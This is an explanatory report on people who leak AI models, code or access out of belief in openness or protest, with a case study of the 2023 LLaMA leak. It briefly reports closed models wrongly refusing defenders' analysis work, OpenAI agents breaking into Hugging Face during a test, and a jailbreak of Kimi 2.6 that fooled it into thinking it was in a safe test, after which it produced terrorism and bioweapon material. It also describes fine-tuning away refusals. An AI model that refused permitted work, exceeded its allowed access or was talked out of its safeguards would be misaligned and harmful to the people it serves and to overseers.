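# People who leak AI models, code and access because they want AI open or oppose the firm

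## What can be leaked, and what counts as an ideological leak

In an ideological leak, someone releases an AI model or its source code, or gives others access to the model, without authorisation, mainly because they believe AI should be open or want to protest against the firm that made it. People in AI security usually suspect competitors, criminal groups and foreign intelligence services, which want a valuable model for themselves, whereas an ideological leaker wants many more people to have it.

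Five cases come up repeatedly. In 2022 intruders broke into NovelAI, a company selling AI writing and image tools, and its code and models became public online. In 2023 LLaMA, a language model that Meta had offered to approved researchers, became available for anyone to download. Early in 2024 somebody posted a file called "miqu", which came from a model by the French firm Mistral. Later that year artists who were testing Sora, OpenAI's video generator, opened it to the public in protest. In 2026 people without permission used Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had withheld from general release. The motive in several of these cases is unknown or in dispute, so it helps to establish first what was leaked and what would count as evidence of a motive.

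### Weights, code and credentials

A trained AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights. Training adjusts billions of them little by little until the model's outputs fit the data. The weights are stored in ordinary but very large computer files. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a study by Sella Nevo and colleagues of how firms could protect these files, put the biggest models of the time in the range of terabytes.

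A model's weights are worth stealing because the model costs so much to train and so little to run. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to produce a thousand tokens (roughly 750 words) once the model is trained. Whoever has the weights avoids nearly all of the cost. They still need suitable hardware and knowledge of the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but RAND noted that an attacker might work out the architecture from the weights.

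The holder also escapes the firm's supervision. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo explained that monitoring stops mattering once a person runs the model independently, and that fine-tuning, a further round of training on a smaller set of data, can remove the refusals the developer trained into the model. Volunteers routinely do this to published models. In *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, CBS News counted more than 8,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", a word for models stripped of their tendency to refuse.

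Source code is the written program that trains the model, runs it or connects it to customers. It contains none of the learned numbers, so a person who has only the code cannot run the trained model. But code can reveal know-how, such as a training method, which might be only a few lines long. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of loss. Stolen weights provide a capability that works at once, while a stolen training method can improve every later model its new owner builds, provided the owner has the computing power, data and engineers to use it. A hobbyist would struggle to meet those conditions, but a rival laboratory may already meet them.

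Access credentials are the passwords, keys and login links that let a user into a system. An outsider with a working key to a hosted model can send it questions and collect the answers without obtaining the weights. Some credentials give access to more, and RAND listed exposed credentials among the ways attackers reach the weights themselves. The consequences of a leaked credential therefore depend on what it gives access to.

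These differences create two kinds of leak. A file leak publishes weights or code without authorisation. An access leak lets unauthorised people use a model that stays on the firm's servers.

A file leak is permanent because every copy is complete. Suppose someone uploads a model at noon and three hundred people have downloaded it by evening. The firm can send the website a takedown notice, which is a legal demand to remove the material, and the website may comply within the hour. But the three hundred copies remain on private disks and run without contacting the firm, and anyone who has one can upload it again. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than a hundred independent experts, treats the fact that nobody can recall published weights as one of their defining properties.

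In an access leak, every request still goes to the firm's machines. The firm can therefore change the safety filters, watch how people use the model, withdraw access or shut the system down, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026). Outsiders keep any text, images or video they made while they had access, but not the model itself. That output may matter a good deal if the model could write working cyberattacks.

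### From published weights to hosted use

What can be leaked depends on how much of a model the firm has chosen to release. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access, access through a cloud service or programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. An open-weight model belongs towards the open end, since its developer has published the weights for anyone to download. Open weights differ from open source, a term that CBS News reserves for models whose source code is public, though a model can be both. The weights of an open-weight model cannot meaningfully be leaked, but its developer may still have unpublished code or a newer version that could be.

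At the guarded end, people can use a model only through the firm's servers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits the researcher Shevlane with the term "structured access" for offering a model through a controlled interface so that the developer can enforce rules, monitor use and revoke permission. An outsider with a borrowed login can cause an access leak under this arrangement, but a file leak requires someone to get the weights off the servers.

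Gated release, in which the developer sends the weights only to applicants it has approved, lies between these two and is harder to classify. Zhang draws the critical boundary at the point where weights become publicly available, because the developer's control ends there. But the risk of a leak starts earlier. An approved applicant holds the same file that a public download would provide and can copy it just as easily, so the firm depends on a licence and on the good faith of every recipient. The same is true of early-access partners (customers, testers or contractors who receive a model before the public does) if the firm gives them the file. If it gives them only a login, it can cancel their access.

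Companies also vary in how committed they are to restricting access to a model. Nevo thought the LLaMA leak was no major security event, since Meta had been giving the model to almost anyone who asked nicely and planned to publish it anyway. He and his colleagues had been less dismissive in *Securing AI Model Weights*, where they wrote that a leading model had already leaked irretrievably once, and arguably twice, citing press reports about LLaMA and the Mistral file.

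### Theft, accident, whistleblowing and imitation

In this report, a leak happens when someone knowingly makes a model, code or access available to people the firm has not approved. People also use the word more loosely, for almost any loss of confidential material.

That excludes silent theft, where the thief keeps the stolen material private. Intelligence services have good reason to keep it private. The SolarWinds intrusion began in 2019, and investigators attribute it to a group sponsored by Russian foreign intelligence. Nevo put the attackers' undetected access at about fourteen months, and publishing what they copied would have ended it. If a thief publishes the material later, the theft also becomes a file leak.

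Accidental exposure has no leaker, as when an engineer sets a storage folder to "public" by mistake or a forgotten copy sits on a badly protected machine. RAND lists both wrong configuration and spare copies among the weaknesses that attackers exploit. If a stranger finds the folder and posts its contents, the stranger has leaked the file and, unlike the engineer, may have had a reason for exposing it.

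A whistleblower who reports to an authority gives a regulator, court or legislature information about what a firm has done. The public does not receive a working model, and the authority usually does not need one. An employee who believes in openness can do this, but the aim is to hold the firm accountable, and the firm keeps its product.

People can also copy a model through its answers. In distillation, a person asks a model many questions and trains another model on the replies, which produces a model that resembles the source but is not identical to it. In extraction, a person uses carefully chosen queries to try to reconstruct all or part of the original. Neither method leaks the firm's own file. RAND included both among the ways to steal a model, and most of the experts it consulted agreed that the feasibility of such AI-specific attacks was very uncertain. Someone who publishes a distilled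 copy may well do so from conviction, and the firm then loses some exclusivity.

### Five motives and the evidence for them

Security analysts have long kept lists of attackers' motives, though the two described here are not specific to AI. A post on a mailing list of OASIS, a standards body, includes the list from VERIS, a taxonomy for recording security incidents. Its entries include ideology or protest, grudge, fun or curiosity or pride, financial gain, and espionage. These are close to the five motives that matter for AI leaks: belief in open AI, grievance against the firm, curiosity or status, money, and service to a state. STIX, a format in which organisations exchange data about attackers, has a list called *MotivationVocab 1.1* with a separate entry for "Information Freedom" under ideology.

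A belief that AI should be open is the easiest motive to claim. Good evidence of it would be a statement released with the file or before it, a record of arguing for openness under the same name, and free distribution to anyone who wants the file. Free distribution alone proves little, since people who want recognition also give files away. A statement that appears only after the firm has identified the leaker deserves less weight, because by then the leaker can also use a principled motive as a defence.

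A grievance usually has a history, such as unpaid work, complaints that managers ignored, a dismissal shortly before the leak, or demands addressed to the firm by name. The VERIS list usefully groups protest with ideology and lists personal offence separately. Testers who publicly object to how a company treats artists are protesting, so they count as ideological leakers even if they have no general view about open models. An employee who posts a file to get even over a lost promotion has only a grievance and does not count.

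Evidence that a leaker acted out of curiosity or for status is often in chat logs. People who want to see whether they can get in tend to swap methods, show off results and share access within a small circle, and they make no demands. There is firmer evidence when the motive is money, such as a ransom note, an offer for sale, a payment, or a job with a competitor that starts the following month. It is hardest for outsiders to establish that a leaker worked for a state, because they need evidence of instructions or payment from an intelligence service, or of servers and software that investigators have already tied to one, and much of that stays classified.

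In many cases none of this material is public, and the proper entry is "Unknown", which is also on the VERIS list. OASIS's STIX specification uses suitably cautious wording, allowing a record of an attacker to include "presumed intent" alongside the behaviour analysts have observed. For AI leaks, the presumption may come from the leaker, the firm or outside observers, who are not equally reliable. The leaker's account is the most direct evidence but also the most self-interested. The firm knows what its logs contain but has a reputation to protect, and Nevo remarked that companies often play down the effects of a breach. Outside observers have neither the leaker's self-interest nor the firm's reputation to protect, but they often have only the file and the place where it appeared to go on.

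One person may also have several motives at once. The STIX format has separate fields for an attacker's primary, secondary and personal motivations, according to Anomali's *Supported Attributes for STIX Entities*. A tester might believe creative tools should belong to everyone, resent having worked for nothing and enjoy the attention when the story breaks. Because the definition of an ideological leak includes the word "mainly", whether this leak qualifies depends on whether the tester would have gone ahead without the resentment or the attention, which often nobody can tell, including the tester.

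The people involved in a leak can also have different motives from one another. According to a description of attacker types on OASIS's mailing list, crime syndicates work for profit even when a client with political or nationalist motives has hired them. Conversely, Nevo named bribery, extortion and an appeal to ideology as ways to turn an employee, so a sincere believer in openness could end up serving a state that has no interest in it. A motive is also different from an intention to do harm. Intel (2015), whose list of ten motives includes ideology, notoriety and disgruntlement, defined motivation as the cause of a harmful action and noted that it need not be hostile.

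### What RAND's attacker levels measure

Many discussions of model security sort attackers by ability. *Securing AI Model Weights* defined the commonly used scale, which has five levels of "operational capacity". The figures below come from the definitions as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint them.

| Level | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateur attempts | One, with limited professional security skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
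| 2. Professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own attack tools, no access |
| 3. Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure but no access; insiders have access and far fewer resources |
| 4. Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million | State resources |
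| 5. Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion | State resources built up over decades |

RAND's third level includes both a lone researcher with a staff badge and a group of ten professional criminals with a million dollars. The researcher has less skill and money, but the access that comes with the badge makes up for it. RAND grouped them because a firm has to invest about the same amount to defend robustly against either, even though the defensive measures overlap only in part.

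RAND also described five matching levels of security. The second, SL 2, leaves insiders out of its threat model, though RAND calls them one of the biggest remaining risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy, which for misuse risks aims at security "generally aligned with RAND SL 2". A firm that does no more than meet this target has not prepared for an employee who decides to publish the weights.

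Nevo's arithmetic suggests how much that omission could matter. Suppose fifty employees can read the full weights, and the firm is 98 per cent sure that each one won't leak them. If their decisions are independent, the chance that none of them leaks is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 per cent. Nevo chose the 98 per cent as an illustration, and no one has measured the real figure. Even if it is much higher, the risk is still noticeable once enough people have access.

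The calculation and the scale both work the same way whether the person who gives in wants money, fears a blackmailer or believes that models belong to the public. RAND built the scale by combining funding, expertise, numbers of people, existing access and infrastructure into a single measure that leaves out motive. Its examples for the third level include terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees and industrial spies. An investigator who places a leaker at that level knows roughly what the person was able to do, but not why they did it.

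RAND's categories fit approved researchers and early-access partners even less well. Its outsiders start without access, and its insiders work within the organisation. A customer who has received the weights by agreement is neither, and can post them without an attack budget.

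## The beliefs used to justify releasing AI without permission

People who leak AI for ideological reasons can draw on arguments much older than modern AI. Programmers, free-software campaigners and open-access activists have debated for decades whether anyone may keep useful information to themselves, and they have disagreed sharply about what people who believe in sharing may do when others withhold it.

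### From the hacker ethic to Sci-Hub

In the late 1950s a group of MIT students, many from the model railway club, spent their nights programming an early computer called the TX-0. They called themselves hackers, which then meant enthusiastic programmers. In *Hackers, Heroes of the Computer Revolution* (1984), the journalist Steven Levy wrote down their unspoken principles, which included "All information should be free" and "Mistrust authority". The students had a practical reason to share their programs, because the TX-0 came with almost no software. They kept the programs in a drawer, where any user could take one and improve it.

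Some of them felt the same way about hardware. When they needed relays or diodes, a few members would wait until dark and take them from wherever MIT kept the parts. Levy observed that they were scrupulously honest in other matters but did not think of this as stealing, and he called it "a willful blindness".

Programmers later defined the *hacker ethic* more carefully. The Jargon File, a glossary of their slang, gives two definitions. The first is a duty to share expertise, chiefly by writing open-source code and helping people get access to information and computers. The second allows breaking into systems for fun and exploration, as long as the intruder commits no theft, vandalism or breach of confidentiality. Publishing a firm's private weights breaches confidentiality, so even the second definition doesn't justify it. According to the entry, only a few hackers go further and believe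 that all proprietary control of information is bad.

Richard Stallman, a programmer at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Lab, reasoned from the golden rule in *The GNU Manifesto* (1985) that if he liked a program, he had to share it with other people who liked it. He thought charging for copies was destructive because it reduced the number of people who could use a program and the ways they could use it. He refused to sign nondisclosure agreements, resigned from the lab so that MIT could not claim his work, and began writing GNU, a free system compatible with Unix, an operating system that companies then licensed for a fee. He had some sympathy for people who broke a licence to copy a program for a friend, but he promised volunteers that with GNU they could "be hospitable to everyone and obey the law".

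The plainest call to break the rules came in the *Guerilla Open Access Manifesto* (2008), by the programmer and activist Aaron Swartz, which was about research articles that publishers keep behind paywalls. An open-access movement was already persuading scholars to publish where anyone could read their work, but Swartz pointed out that this would leave everything published earlier behind paywalls. He told students, librarians and scientists with library access that they had a duty to share it, and noted with approval that many already traded passwords. He then urged them to download journals and upload them to file-sharing networks, as civil disobedience against unjust laws. An approved researcher with a copy of a restricted AI model is in much the same position as the readers Swartz addressed.

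*Just about Anything You Want* (Jackson, 2016) recounts how police arrested Swartz, then 24, in January 2011 for downloading 4.8 million articles from the journal archive JSTOR with a laptop hidden in a cupboard at MIT. Federal prosecutors brought thirteen charges and tried to use the manifesto, which he had signed years earlier, as proof that he meant to publish the articles. He never published them, and people disputed both how much of the manifesto he had written and whether it still reflected his views, so his intent remained open to argument. He died by suicide in 2013, before any trial.

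Alexandra Elbakyan, a programmer from Kazakhstan, put the idea into practice. In 2011 she started Sci-Hub, a website that has given readers free access to more than 74 million articles. It fetched many of them through university logins. Elbakyan said supporters had donated logins, while publishers alleged that some came from phishing, in which a fake message tricks people into revealing a password. Publishers won judgments against Sci-Hub in American courts, but it kept running by moving to new web addresses.

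### The argument over open weights

Some powerful companies now also argue for open AI. On 24 July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026), asking US policymakers not to restrict open-weight models. It had 25 signatories that day, including Microsoft, Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face. By 3 August the copy on Microsoft's website listed more than 270 companies and organisations. In *Open letters about AI development* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison interpreted the letter as an attempt to prevent a ban or limits that the US government might impose on safety grounds.

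The signatories' broadest argument is about power. They want many organisations to be able to build on advanced models, so that the gains do not go only to a few firms and one supplier's failure does not disrupt everyone. Open weights let more people use a model, but they do less to spread the ability to make the next one, which still takes a great deal of money and computing power.

Scientists also want a model's weights so that they can repeat experiments. A firm can alter or retire a hosted model at any time, and then nobody can repeat earlier experiments on it, but a downloaded copy doesn't change. Researchers can also study the internal workings of a downloaded model, which firms rarely expose through a hosted service. This is a good argument for giving researchers the weights, but a gated release would do that too. To reproduce a model from scratch, researchers would also need the training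 data and code, which many open-weight developers don't release.

The signatories also expect security to improve when more people can look for flaws, as they believe it has with open-source software. A recent example involved Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into during a test in July 2026. Its investigators found that closed models refused to help them analyze the attack because the safeguards wrongly flagged the work as an attack, so they used open-weight models instead, CBS News reported. This is evidence that defenders can need a model they control, though the closed firms could also fix the problem by giving vetted defenders a less restricted version.

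The comparison with software has a weakness, however. People who run an open-source web server install repairs because they want its flaws fixed, but someone who wants a model's help with a crime has no reason to install a repair that would stop the model from helping.

Independence from vendors is probably the argument that persuades companies most. The signatories want customers to be free to keep their own data, adapt a model to their needs and avoid being tied to one supplier. Cost matters too. AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026) reports that the chief executives of Microsoft and Palantir had both argued that running models in customers' own data centres would help control it.

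These are commercial interests, and Fortune (2026) asked whether the companies' enthusiasm was genuine. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted that Google and OpenAI signed although most of what they offer is closed. The arguments may be right regardless of who makes them. But signing commits a company only to opposing restrictions, not to publishing any model of its own, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of how many people think closed models should be open.

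The case against open weights is that a release is permanent, its safeguards are easy to remove and the developer can't monitor how the model is used. The signatories concede the loss of control and add that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on an open-weight model are "effectively meaningless". By contrast, users of Anthropic's model Claude were working on the company's servers, so Anthropic could ban accounts that had used it in ways that might support biological weapons development.

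CBS News also described a test by Mindgard, a security company, on Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Moonshot. A researcher tampered with the model's standing instructions and persuaded it that it was running in a safe test environment. Within a week, by Mindgard's account, the model had produced material on terrorist plots, cyberattacks and biological weapons. People also trick closed models into misbehaving, and Mindgard's founder called the practice common and relatively easy, which weakens the test as evidence against open weights. But unlike a firm that hosts a closed model, Moonshot would have no way of noticing if someone did this on a private machine.

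Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) identified Anthropic as the only frontier AI lab that declined to sign the letter. A few days after the letter appeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's position in a post on its website. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses. But he rejected the assumptions that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

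Amodei's example was biology, where he feared that a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to produce and distribute. In software, a defender can sometimes repair a flaw within days. The dispute is therefore largely about what a given model can do and how fast people can respond. Amodei wanted to settle this before release through mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in the outcome. Still, the proposal matters for leaks, because someone who publishes an unreleased model may do so before testing is finished.

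### What a leaker has to add

A person could agree with every word of the letter and still condemn a leak. The signatories themselves describe unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models as a legitimate concern. To get from a belief in openness to an unauthorised release, a leaker needs an argument with four premises:

1. This model ought to be open.
2. Its owner will not open it.
3. Lawful means of achieving the same end are inadequate.
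4. The benefit of releasing it outweighs the harm, including the wrong of breaking a promise.

The letter only partly supports the claim that this model ought to be open. It argues for having good open models in the world, which is compatible with some models staying closed. A leaker can find stronger support in Stallman, who held that intellectual property is a licence society grants for its own benefit, so a firm's ownership of a model does not settle whether it may withhold it. A leaker might add that the firm trained the model on text and images the public made, which would fit Swartz's phrase "private theft of public culture" rather well.

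The best reply is that someone has to pay for training. Stallman expected programmers to keep programming for less money because they enjoyed it, and he was largely right. But AI models also need chips and electricity, and investors would have less reason to fund expensive training if they expected someone to give away the result. Stallman suggested a tax to pay for free software, and a similar tax could pay for open models, but a leak does not set up any funding for the next model.

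Leakers have to predict whether the owner will open the model, and they can get it wrong. OpenAI withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2 in February 2019, citing fears of misuse, and published it that November. Meta was planning to publish LLaMA anyway, according to Nevo. A leaker can answer that owners often open a model only after it has stopped mattering, and that a company whose business depends on closed models is very unlikely to open them.

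Swartz had a good case that lawful means were inadequate, because a reader who needs a particular article from 1950 cannot use a different one, and nobody can lawfully write a replacement. Most people who want an AI model, however, want the work it does, and another model may do that nearly as well. The leaker's best answer is that people sometimes need the original, for example when researchers want to know why a system that millions of people use behaves as it does. That is a fair point, but it supports giving the model to independent examiners, not to everyone.

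Weighing benefit against harm is the hardest part. If similar open models already exist, a leak does little harm but also little good. If the model is far ahead of them, both the benefits and the dangers may be large, and the leaker is likely to know least about the dangers. Publishing also can't be undone, while someone who waits can still publish later. But waiting can do harm too, because a defensive tool that arrives next year doesn't help a hospital that is under attack this week.

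Nevo's arithmetic about fifty employees also applies to fifty approved researchers who hold a file that would do more harm than good if made public. Even if each is very unlikely to misjudge this, one of them may well do so and publish the file. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everybody, and this applies to sincere and careful people as much as to reckless ones. A leaker can reply that the firm also decides for everybody and has money at stake, but that is a reason to involve a regulator or the public, which an anonymous upload does not do.

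An approved researcher or early-access partner who leaks a model also breaks a promise, because they got the model by agreeing to conditions. The leaker may say that nobody is bound by a promise to do wrong, or that the firm was able to dictate the terms. Stallman's conduct is a strong answer to this, because he held the leaker's view of ownership and still would not sign an agreement he intended to break. Breaking the promise also hurts other researchers if the firm responds by approving fewer of them. An intruder has made no promise, but has broken into someone else's system, which needs its own justification.

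Swartz's appeal to civil disobedience is also hard to apply to anonymous leaks. He complained that sharing was going on "in the dark" and asked people to come into the light. In the tradition he invoked, protesters usually break a law openly and accept the penalty, which shows they are serious and lets others hold them to account. Someone who uploads a model under a throwaway name does neither, though fear of prison is an understandable reason.

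### Protest without a belief in openness

A protester has to argue instead that the firm has wronged somebody, that ordinary complaint has failed or would fail, and that breaking the rules is a proportionate way to pressure the firm. The artists who opened up Sora, for instance, objected to how OpenAI treated its testers. This argument does not depend on any view about who should own AI, so someone could make it while thinking that the model should stay closed or that nobody should have built it.

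One way to tell protest from a belief in openness is to ask what would satisfy the person. If the firm could end the dispute by paying people, apologising or changing a policy, while keeping the model to itself, the release was a protest. Someone who believes in openness would still want the model published. Swartz had both motives, since he hoped to end the privatisation of knowledge as well as send a strong message against it.

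The protester's argument is easiest to defend when the release is brief. An hour of public access may be enough to get a grievance into the newspapers, and the firm can then shut off the access. But published weights will still be circulating long after the firm has given in. A firm can fairly reply that its critics could have resigned and published their complaint without giving anyone access. Protesters tend to doubt that a complaint that does the firm no harm would get much attention, and they are often right.

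### What most believers do instead

Believers in open AI have usually followed Stallman's example. In 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2, two recent master's graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, trained their own version from OpenAI's published description and put it online. They did this without breaking into any system or violating any agreement. They estimated that the computing would cost about $50,000.

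Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, also trained a model of the same size that year and announced that he would release it. He believed in sharing, and no contract prevented him from releasing his own model. But after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere, he decided not to release it because he accepted that developers needed time to work out norms for releasing powerful systems.

In 2020 Leahy and others founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that set out to build an open counterpart to OpenAI's next model, GPT-3. GPT-3 was much larger, and people could use it only through OpenAI's servers. EleutherAI published its training data and a series of models, the largest of which, in 2022, had 20 billion weights, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. The group's name is now on the July 2026 letter.

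By 2026, people who believe AI should be open have many lawful ways to act on that belief. Moonshot publishes its most powerful model, Kimi K3, which in the company's own tests beats some leading closed models at certain tasks but trails the best of them overall. OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind offer some open-weight models, and thousands of people adapt and republish them on Hugging Face. Known leaks are few by comparison. Some leaks surely never come to light, and the signatories of the letter are organisations, which have more to lose than an anonymous individual. Even so, most people who believe AI should be open clearly do not leak it.

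The lawful route depends on someone paying for it. Stallman could divide the work of replacing Unix among part-time volunteers because Unix consisted of hundreds of separate utilities, and one volunteer could rewrite each. Training a large model usually takes one long run on many expensive chips working together, and EleutherAI relied on companies to provide the hardware. Most of today's strong open-weight models come from companies, which can stop publishing them at any time. If enough companies stopped, the claim that lawful means are inadequate would be much easier to defend.

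## How LLaMA escaped a release meant for approved researchers

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and offered it only to researchers who applied. A week later anyone could download it. According to the best first-hand account, the files came from someone Meta had approved, who had received them in the ordinary way. Nobody seems to have broken into Meta's systems.

### The form and the link

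LLaMA came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. It appealed to hobbyists because it was small for its ability. According to The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*, Meta claimed that the version with 13 billion weights beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 on many tests. That version could run on a single data-centre chip, which people could rent for a few dollars an hour.

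Meta argued that researchers could not fix problems such as bias and false information in large models while so few of them could study one. Under the terms quoted in Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta would decide on access case by case and consider academics, people in government and civil society organisations, and industrial research laboratories. The licence ruled out commercial use.

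Applicants filled in a Google form. According to the instructions in Meta's *LLaMA*, the project's page on the code-sharing site GitHub, Meta then emailed approved applicants a signed link, a web address containing a code that authorises the download. The applicant pasted the link into a short script, which fetched the files.

It isn't clear how carefully Meta read the applications. The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMA leak* cites Reddit users' comments that Meta gave access "without much questioning". Nevo had the same impression, but neither he nor the Reddit users were relying on Meta's records.

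### The torrent and Presser's copy

On 3 March a user called "llamanon" posted a torrent of the model on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People downloading a torrent also pass pieces of the file to one another, so a firm has no central server to shut down. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* dates the post to the previous evening and places it in a thread where users tried out chatbots for role-play.

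Somebody then opened a pull request, a proposed code change, on Meta's own LLaMA page to add the torrent link and "save bandwidth". The request also included the address of Meta's application form. Analytics India Magazine took this as a dig at having to apply. The request stayed on Meta's page for days, and a commenter on Slashdot's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* wondered whether the affair was a publicity stunt. Meta's slow response is weak evidence of that, especially since the company was soon trying to remove copies elsewhere.

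The files were genuine. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, compared them with the version Meta had distributed and told The Verge that they matched.

The fullest first-hand account comes from Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who had helped to start EleutherAI. In a transcript of his interview with The Verge, posted under his username, shawwn (2023) said he had started downloading the torrent but did not want to wait more than 16 hours for it to finish. In the files that had already arrived, he found a working download link, apparently the one Meta had sent to the leaker. It let him download the model from Meta's servers at 220 megabytes a second. He could start experimenting with the model within about half an hour, and he told people on Twitter about the link.

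Meta shut off the link within two hours. Presser was at a party with friends at about 2 a.m., but he went down to the basement and spent 90 minutes copying the files to a storage service run by the internet company Cloudflare. Most storage services charge for every gigabyte downloaded, which would have made a popular 219-gigabyte model expensive to give away, but Cloudflare's didn't. His announcement drew more than 140,000 views, and he assumed thousands of people had downloaded the model.

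From 6 March Meta asked websites to remove copies. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, shared a notice that described one upload as an "unauthorized distribution" of Meta's property, and he warned users not to post the weights. On 20 March Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice aimed at Presser's page, though lawyers can dispute whether copyright covers weights. GitHub applied the notice to the page and everyone's copies of it, 403 in total. But these pages held a script for downloading the model, and removing them did not affect the torrent, whose pieces came from users' own computers.

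### Who llamanon was, and why they did it

Meta refused to tell The Verge where the leak came from, and press reports at the time did not identify llamanon. Presser doubted that llamanon was a Meta employee, because Meta had been sending links to selected outsiders. He thought Meta could identify llamanon by checking the link in the torrent against its list of approved applicants.

Analytics India Magazine went further and described the identifier in the files as a code that Meta had put there to catch leakers. Presser's description is more convincing because it fits Meta's instructions, which required every applicant to paste a personal link into the download script. The link was probably meant only for delivery, though it was also traceable. By tracing it, Meta could have identified the approved applicant but not necessarily the person who posted the files, since the applicant might have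 shared the link with a colleague or someone might have taken it from their email.

Many people have inferred that the leak was meant to support open AI. Vice, The Verge and Analytics India Magazine reported no statement of principle, earlier campaigning or demand to Meta from llamanon. Llamanon gave the model away, which makes money an unlikely motive but doesn't prove a belief in openness. The joke about saving bandwidth suggests impatience with gated access, but someone else may have made it.

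Users of the thread where the torrent appeared wanted chatbots for role-play, and no company would filter what a model wrote on their own machines. Llamanon may instead have wanted such a model for personal use, or the thanks of the other users, though this is also a guess. In the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo agreed with the suggestion that one person had the weights and published them "because they could and wanted to".

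Presser's motives are much better documented, which may be one reason people attribute a belief in openness to llamanon too. In the notes to his download script, *llama-dl*, Presser (shawwn) called "power to the people" an overused phrase but said that individual hackers should be able to experiment with the same tools as professional researchers. He gave this reason at the time, under his own name, and charged nothing, so it is good evidence that he believed it. He also admitted to curiosity and impatience, and told The Verge that the idea of making the copy was "too enticing". But he was spreading a model that someone else had already leaked, so his reasons don't show why llamanon leaked it.

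Presser accepted that giving everyone such models might become dangerous within the next ten years, but he believed that was still some way off. He recalled similar warnings about GPT-2, which in his view had done no widespread damage. He also argued that his opinion hardly mattered, since determined people could get the torrent anyway. That argument is less persuasive, because his copy was several times faster to download than the torrent and he was proud of how many people it had reached.

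### Meta and its critics

Meta did not deny the leak. It told Vice that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process", but that its release strategy still balanced responsibility and openness. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reported that Meta kept sharing LLaMA with approved researchers, and Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (2023) added that Meta would not give up its open research.

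By then the approval process restrained only people willing to obey it. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, pointed out that bad actors would use the leaked copy while conscientious researchers respected Meta's terms. A Stanford team, for instance, had adapted LLaMA to follow instructions but was withholding the adapted model's weights while it talked to Meta.

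Critics of openness blamed Meta for the leak. Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher, called releasing such models "a terrible idea" and predicted a flood of personalised spam and phishing. The researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan replied that people had been predicting a wave of malicious use for some time, but nobody seemed to have documented any cases. This was a fair challenge in March 2023, though it concerned models that had been in use for a while, whereas LLaMA had been public for only a few days.

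Others objected to limiting access to approved researchers. Di Ferrante welcomed open systems because they would prevent OpenAI and a few similar companies from becoming the only suppliers. Willison, in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, wrote a week after the leak that the technology was too important for a small group of companies to control entirely. Both were arguing for open models in general rather than for leaking LLaMA.

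Stella Biderman, the director of EleutherAI, supported openness but criticised the leak. She told The Verge that releasing technology would become harder for everyone if people did not respect good-faith attempts to share it. Meta could have pulled back from sharing its models after the leak, but it did not.

### The senators' letter

On 6 June two US senators, Blumenthal and Hawley (2023), wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on behalf of the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. They accepted that open models help researchers find flaws and stop a few companies from dominating the field. But they thought Meta should have known the model would spread with such "seemingly minimal protections". They put "leak" in quotation marks and noted that Meta's chief AI scientist had described open models as key to the company's commercial success.

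The senators compared LLaMA with ChatGPT. When asked to write a note in which someone poses as a person's son and begs for money, ChatGPT refused and LLaMA complied. Meta could have trained LLaMA to refuse too, but anyone with the weights can train refusals out again, so the comparison supports keeping such a model on the firm's servers. The senators asked whether Meta had considered doing that, either by offering LLaMA through a programming interface or by letting researchers run it in a restricted environment at Meta. Either option would have prevented this leak, but it would also have ruled out some of the research that, as the senators acknowledged in their letter, is harder to do on closed systems.

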